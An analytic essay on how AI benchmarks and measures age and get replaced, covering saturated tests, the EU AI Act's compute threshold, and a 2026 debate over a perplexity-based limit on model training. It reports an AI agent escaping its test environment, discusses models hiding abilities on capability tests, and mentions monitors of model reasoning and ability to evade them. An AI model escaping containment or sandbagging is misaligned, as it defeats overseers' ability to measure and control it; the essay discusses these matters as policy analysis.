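Another problem comes from assuming that one number can describe a model. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than the index predicted and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.90 between single benchmarks and the index. These correlations are bound to be high because the index includes the benchmarks, but the lowest is 0.46. Someone who needs a model with the skill that benchmark tests cannot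 rely on the index instead. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes versions of the index for software engineering, mathematics and other fields, which estimate each model's capability from the tests in one field.

The result also depends on how the questions are grouped into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, even though no model had answered any new questions.

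Finally, a converter needs models with test scores on both sides. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after adjustment. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch AI gives priority to leading models and has patchier results for small ones. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's software for internal use and added many private benchmarks. Few models have scores on both the private and the public tests, so Anthropic's internal figures are not comparable with the public index, even though the method is the same.

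### Tests with a planned replacement

If users know in advance that a test will be replaced, they do not have to agree each time on whether to abandon it. The translation conference WMT, for example, uses a new test every year. Its organisers collect recent texts, commission human translations, and give all contestants the same material. Systems cannot have learned the reference translations beforehand, and all scores from the same year's contest are comparable.

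Outside the contest, though, researchers could keep using old test sets, and many did. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, reported its main translation results on WMT's English–German and English–French test sets from 2014. Newer sets existed, but the competing systems it used for comparison had scores on the older ones. The yearly renewal of test sets did not displace the BLEU metric either, so renewing one part of an evaluation can leave the others unchanged.

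The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a consortium that includes most large computer makers, controls when its benchmarks go out of official use. It publishes sets of programs that measure processor speed and has replaced the main set at least five times since 1989. After a new set comes out, SPEC accepts results on both for a while and then retires the old one. For example, it released a new set in June 2017 and stopped accepting results for the 2006 set the following January. Anyone can still run the old programs, but a manufacturer can no longer get a new official result from them.

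SPEC can retire a set of benchmarks because manufacturers want SPEC to publish their results. When the maker of a downloadable AI benchmark retires it, companies can still run it and announce their scores. SPEC is also slow to replace its sets. Its 2006 set lasted eleven years, far longer than most AI tests remain useful. Because each set has its own programs and reference computer, scores from different sets are not comparable.

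LiveBench, which began in 2024, takes many of its questions from recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles, and replaces some of its questions at intervals. Gradual replacement avoids a sudden break between versions, but not the underlying trade-off.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and replaces a sixth of them every month, oldest first. An old model scores about 80% in January. At the same time, the developer of a new model collects its training data, which includes every question then public. The developer tests the new model some months later, and it gets a similar score.

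| Months until the new model's test | Questions written since its data were collected | Questions both models have answered | Margin of error for the gap on shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 3.5 points |
| 1 | 167 | 833 | 3.8 points |
| 3 | 500 | 500 | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 833 | 167 | 8.6 points |
| 6 | 1,000 | 0 | No direct comparison |

Replacing an old question with a new one removes a question the model may have memorised, but it also leaves one fewer question for comparing the model with the older one. Having fewer shared questions makes the comparison less precise. The margins of error are rough, since they ignore that both models find some questions harder than others. The more serious problem is that the shared questions are the ones the newer model could have seen in training, so the comparison over time relies on the least trustworthy part of the test.

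Comparing overall scores on the old and new questions does not help much, because the new questions may be harder, as the second set of ImageNet photographs probably was. The reliable solution is to run the old model on the new questions. This costs money, and although it is straightforward for a model anyone can download, it is impossible for one that a company has withdrawn from service.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend renewing benchmarks periodically and want designers to decide at the outset what will lead them to revise or retire a benchmark. Their evidence for renewal consists mostly of examples, and their own figures for LiveBench show its top models scoring close together. New questions protect a test against memorisation, but they do not make it harder. Someone also has to write and check them every few months, for less recognition than a new benchmark would bring.

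Saxon and colleagues would go further and generate a new test for each use. Their example is an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a discount the airline did not offer but then had to honour. A developer could have another language model play difficult customers and check the chatbot's replies against the airline's written policy. The conversations would differ every time, so the chatbot could not memorise the test. But an airline with other rules would have a different test, so a ranking across companies would mean little. That matters little to a buyer with one job in mind, but a researcher who wants to compare methods would lose most of what a benchmark provides.

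### The conditions for escape

Four AI measures give some idea of what a departure requires.

| Measure | Could users gain by leaving alone? | Was a successor available? | Did its maker or a prominent group lead? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and HumanEval | Yes, once scores neared the ceiling | Yes | No | Nearly all developers left by 2025 |
| GLUE | Yes, for the best models | Yes | Yes | Leading laboratories moved to SuperGLUE |
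| SWE-bench Verified | Not while it showed a lead | Yes, but a faulty one | Yes | Users were divided in mid-2026 |
| BLEU | Very little | Yes, for major languages | Yes | Nearly all papers still used it in 2020–2023 |

Individual users' incentives seem to matter most. Developers moved away from GSM8K and HumanEval without anyone leading them, whereas BLEU survived even after the organisers of WMT's metrics contest told researchers to stop using it. These four cases were chosen because they are famous, so they cannot prove a rule, but Arthur's model implies the same pattern. When users would be worse off leaving on their own, somebody has to change their incentives, as a reviewer does by asking for a better metric, or as SPEC does by refusing new results on an old test.

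A successor has to be ready when people are ready to leave the old test. OpenAI's second withdrawal gave developers a reason to give up SWE-bench Pro, but there was no agreed replacement. A period in which people report scores on both tests helps, and it also provides the models tested on both that are needed to convert scores between them. The owner of a leaderboard could require both scores for some months before closing the old list.

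None of these conditions concerns quality. SWE-bench Pro had a famous sponsor, working software and plenty of room for scores to improve, and it attracted users before anyone had published a thorough check of its tasks. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. The leaderboard's owner would publish audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

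The second score could make it unnecessary to leave some benchmarks. An evaluator that has kept its task-by-task results on SWE-bench Verified can drop the 82 faulty tasks and recalculate old models' scores on the other 418 without rerunning them. That would correct for the faulty tests, though not for solutions that models saw in training. Such audits are also starting to need less human work. In OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro, AI agents with one researcher making the final judgement found 200 broken tasks, while a team of five engineers per task found 249. A benchmark's maker could therefore run a first check this way before asking researchers to switch to it.

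## Measures written into laws and agreements

Developers dropped GSM8K without needing permission, and a researcher who drops a benchmark mainly loses comparisons with other results. But when a law or an agreement names the measure, a developer that ignores it breaks a rule, and if the measure is set by law, the developer risks a fine. Reporting a second measure as well does not help, because the first still determines the developer's duties.

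Companies also make investments to comply with a rule that are hard to reverse. They hire staff, keep records and write customer contracts around the number in the rule, and some may plan their products to stay just below it. They then have reason to oppose a better measure, especially one that would put them over the threshold.

Changing an agreement between companies requires the signatories' consent. Suppose six laboratories have signed, and each is 90% likely to accept a new measure, independently of the others. If the agreement requires unanimity, the change has a $0.9^6 \approx 53\%$ chance of passing. If four votes out of six are enough, the chance is 98%. A measure that suits one laboratory often hurts a rival, so the chance of unanimity may be lower than 53%.

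Rules also have an advantage over custom. The organisers of WMT's metrics contest could only ask researchers to stop using BLEU, whereas a legislator can make everyone switch measures on the same day. Although a rule makes it harder for anyone to abandon a measure individually, it makes it easier for everyone to switch together, provided that whoever can change the rule does so.

### The EU's computing threshold

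The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is just below the threshold, but training it on 20 trillion tokens would put it above.

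The developer of a model above the threshold has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider when it classifies a model individually, including the number of parameters, the training data, the computation, the number of users, and "benchmarks and evaluations" of the model's abilities, but the Act names no specific benchmark. This was prudent, because if it had named MMLU, developers would now have to report a score to the Commission that cannot separate the leading models. Leaked test questions do not affect training computation, and developers can estimate it before training starts.

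Even so, a fixed number goes out of date. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year. After three years, a model trained with $1.25 \times 10^{24}$ operations can do what once took $10^{25}$, but it falls below the threshold at which the Act presumes a model is risky. Meanwhile, the leading models will have improved, so a model just above the threshold may be nowhere near the most advanced. People who agree that the threshold is out of date may therefore disagree about whether to lower it, because they worry about dangerous abilities, or raise it, because they read the Act's definition literally.

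The AI Act allows the Commission to change the threshold and add benchmarks and indicators through a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers granted by the European Parliament and the Council. The Commission must consult national experts first. The change takes effect if neither institution objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. By comparison, the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to law. A delegated act is fast enough to update a computing threshold, but probably too slow for a named test like FrontierMath Tier 4, which saturated in fourteen months.

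The Commission can also classify an individual model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue for an exception. Developers have good reason to seek exceptions but no reason to report a model that the threshold has missed, so a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such models.

This power is better suited to updating an outdated number than to replacing an outdated measure. Under Article 51, the Commission can amend the threshold and add other indicators, but it apparently cannot remove computation as the basis for the presumption without new legislation. The Article also sets no review date. The Commission is to act "when necessary", so someone has to decide when that is. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the Act, part of its Digital Omnibus, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems and left the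 computing threshold unchanged.

### How perplexity works

OpenAI has suggested a different yardstick for a future agreement between AI companies. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage and, before each token, assigns a probability to every possible next token. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

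$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}.$$

Suppose a passage continues with "closed the door", and the model gave these three words probabilities of 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely words. The loss is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. A model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2 and a loss of 0.69.

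*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives figures of roughly 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and less than 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. These figures are the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Perplexity itself cannot be below 1. According to *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), OpenAI measured them on computer code that it had kept out of training.

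The figures describe a model after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to teach it to solve problems and follow instructions.

### The case for a perplexity limit

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. If so, better prediction is an early sign of new abilities, including ones nobody has thought to test. In a passage quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki predicts further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

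Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that the measure kept tracking progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. It also reflects efficiency improvements, which a computing threshold misses. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to computation for this reason.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and on what they must achieve before crossing it, such as developing a successor to today's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, included this idea in a broader proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to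 Keep Humans in Control*, they reason that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits they propose could loosen as safety methods improve.

The reason for shared limits is that a company that slows down alone falls behind. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from its test environment, and that the pause had hurt it competitively. Contaminated benchmarks stay in use for the same reason, since a company that stops using them alone puts itself at a disadvantage.

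### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift it by changing the training setup or test format, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

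For the first drawback, Kaplan compares losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists the figures for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but index scores of 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's own graph also supports Kaplan. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the graph shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

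Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best open models (margin of error 35% to 75%). If that also held for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress. It might slow progress less than that, since companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning.

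The number is easy to change partly because it depends on the unit used. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's software splits text into more tokens than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one splits it into 120 tokens and the other into 150, their average losses are 1.0 and 0.8, a difference about as large as OpenAI's whole improvement since GPT-3.5. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead is a simple conversion that removes the difference. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that, for now, only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

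Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. Unlike a leaderboard, a limit rewards developers for making a model look weak. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some real text a probability of zero. A subtler version might make one token in a hundred about 22,000 times less likely, which would raise the loss by 0.1, for example from 0.70 to 0.80. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors inspect the training data and code and try to bring out hidden abilities. They admit that it may be unclear what counts as cheating if a company changes its training goal for other reasons.

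But a model can also hide its abilities on the capability tests that Anthropic favours, and Davidmanheim thinks pretraining perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives. Kaplan's first objection is the best supported, but it applies to a limit based on loss alone. Pachocki had already named this weakness and also asked for other measurements. Kaplan would track overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The two companies disagree more about how much weight to give loss than about whether to combine measures.

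Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit despite these faults, although they prefer other ways of slowing AI down. They worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, then catch up quickly once it was lifted. They also fear that one limit could crowd out others, but think the benefit of establishing any real standard probably outweighs that risk.

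### David's tests before the choice is made

David's first test for path dependence is whether several lasting outcomes are possible, and at present they seem to be. Companies could set limits on loss, on Kaplan's set of measures or on computing power, or they could agree to wait before deploying new models. OpenAI has not named a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty, so no company is bound yet.

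However, the feedback that could make perplexity last has already begun. Kaplan criticised using loss as a limit but published Anthropic's loss curve alongside the criticism, and Don't Worry About the Vase has called on Google to publish its figures too. Each new curve makes loss a more convenient basis for an agreement, although the effect is small until the companies measure loss on the same text and in the same units.

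The second test is whether the choice depends on causes unrelated to its later consequences. Pachocki defends perplexity on its merits, but companies already calculate loss while they train models, and OpenAI was the first to publish a long series. If perplexity is adopted mainly because the numbers were already available, its later effect on how companies train models would have played no part in the decision, and the choice would be the sort of accident David had in mind.

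The terms of the agreement determine whether a poor choice of measure could be corrected. Researchers adopted BLEU before a much better metric existed, whereas critics have already described the faults of a loss limit, though no one has adopted one yet. If companies chose loss alone and kept it, they would be doing so despite these warnings, but it would be an avoidable error only if a combined measure proved better and affordable, which nobody has yet tested.

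The proposal could become a rule fairly quickly. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Altman has presented perplexity as a way to work toward the common standards the accord promises. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding.

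In Arthur's model, changing the outcome is easy only at the start. Larsen and colleagues hope that companies would amend a perplexity standard as its faults appeared, but signatories who benefit from those faults could refuse. The companies could guard against this by agreeing at the outset to publish a second measure beside loss, let a majority change the limit, and have an outside body settle disputes. They could also give the limit an expiry date, so that it would lapse unless they agreed to keep it. But if they then failed to agree on a replacement, there would be no limit.
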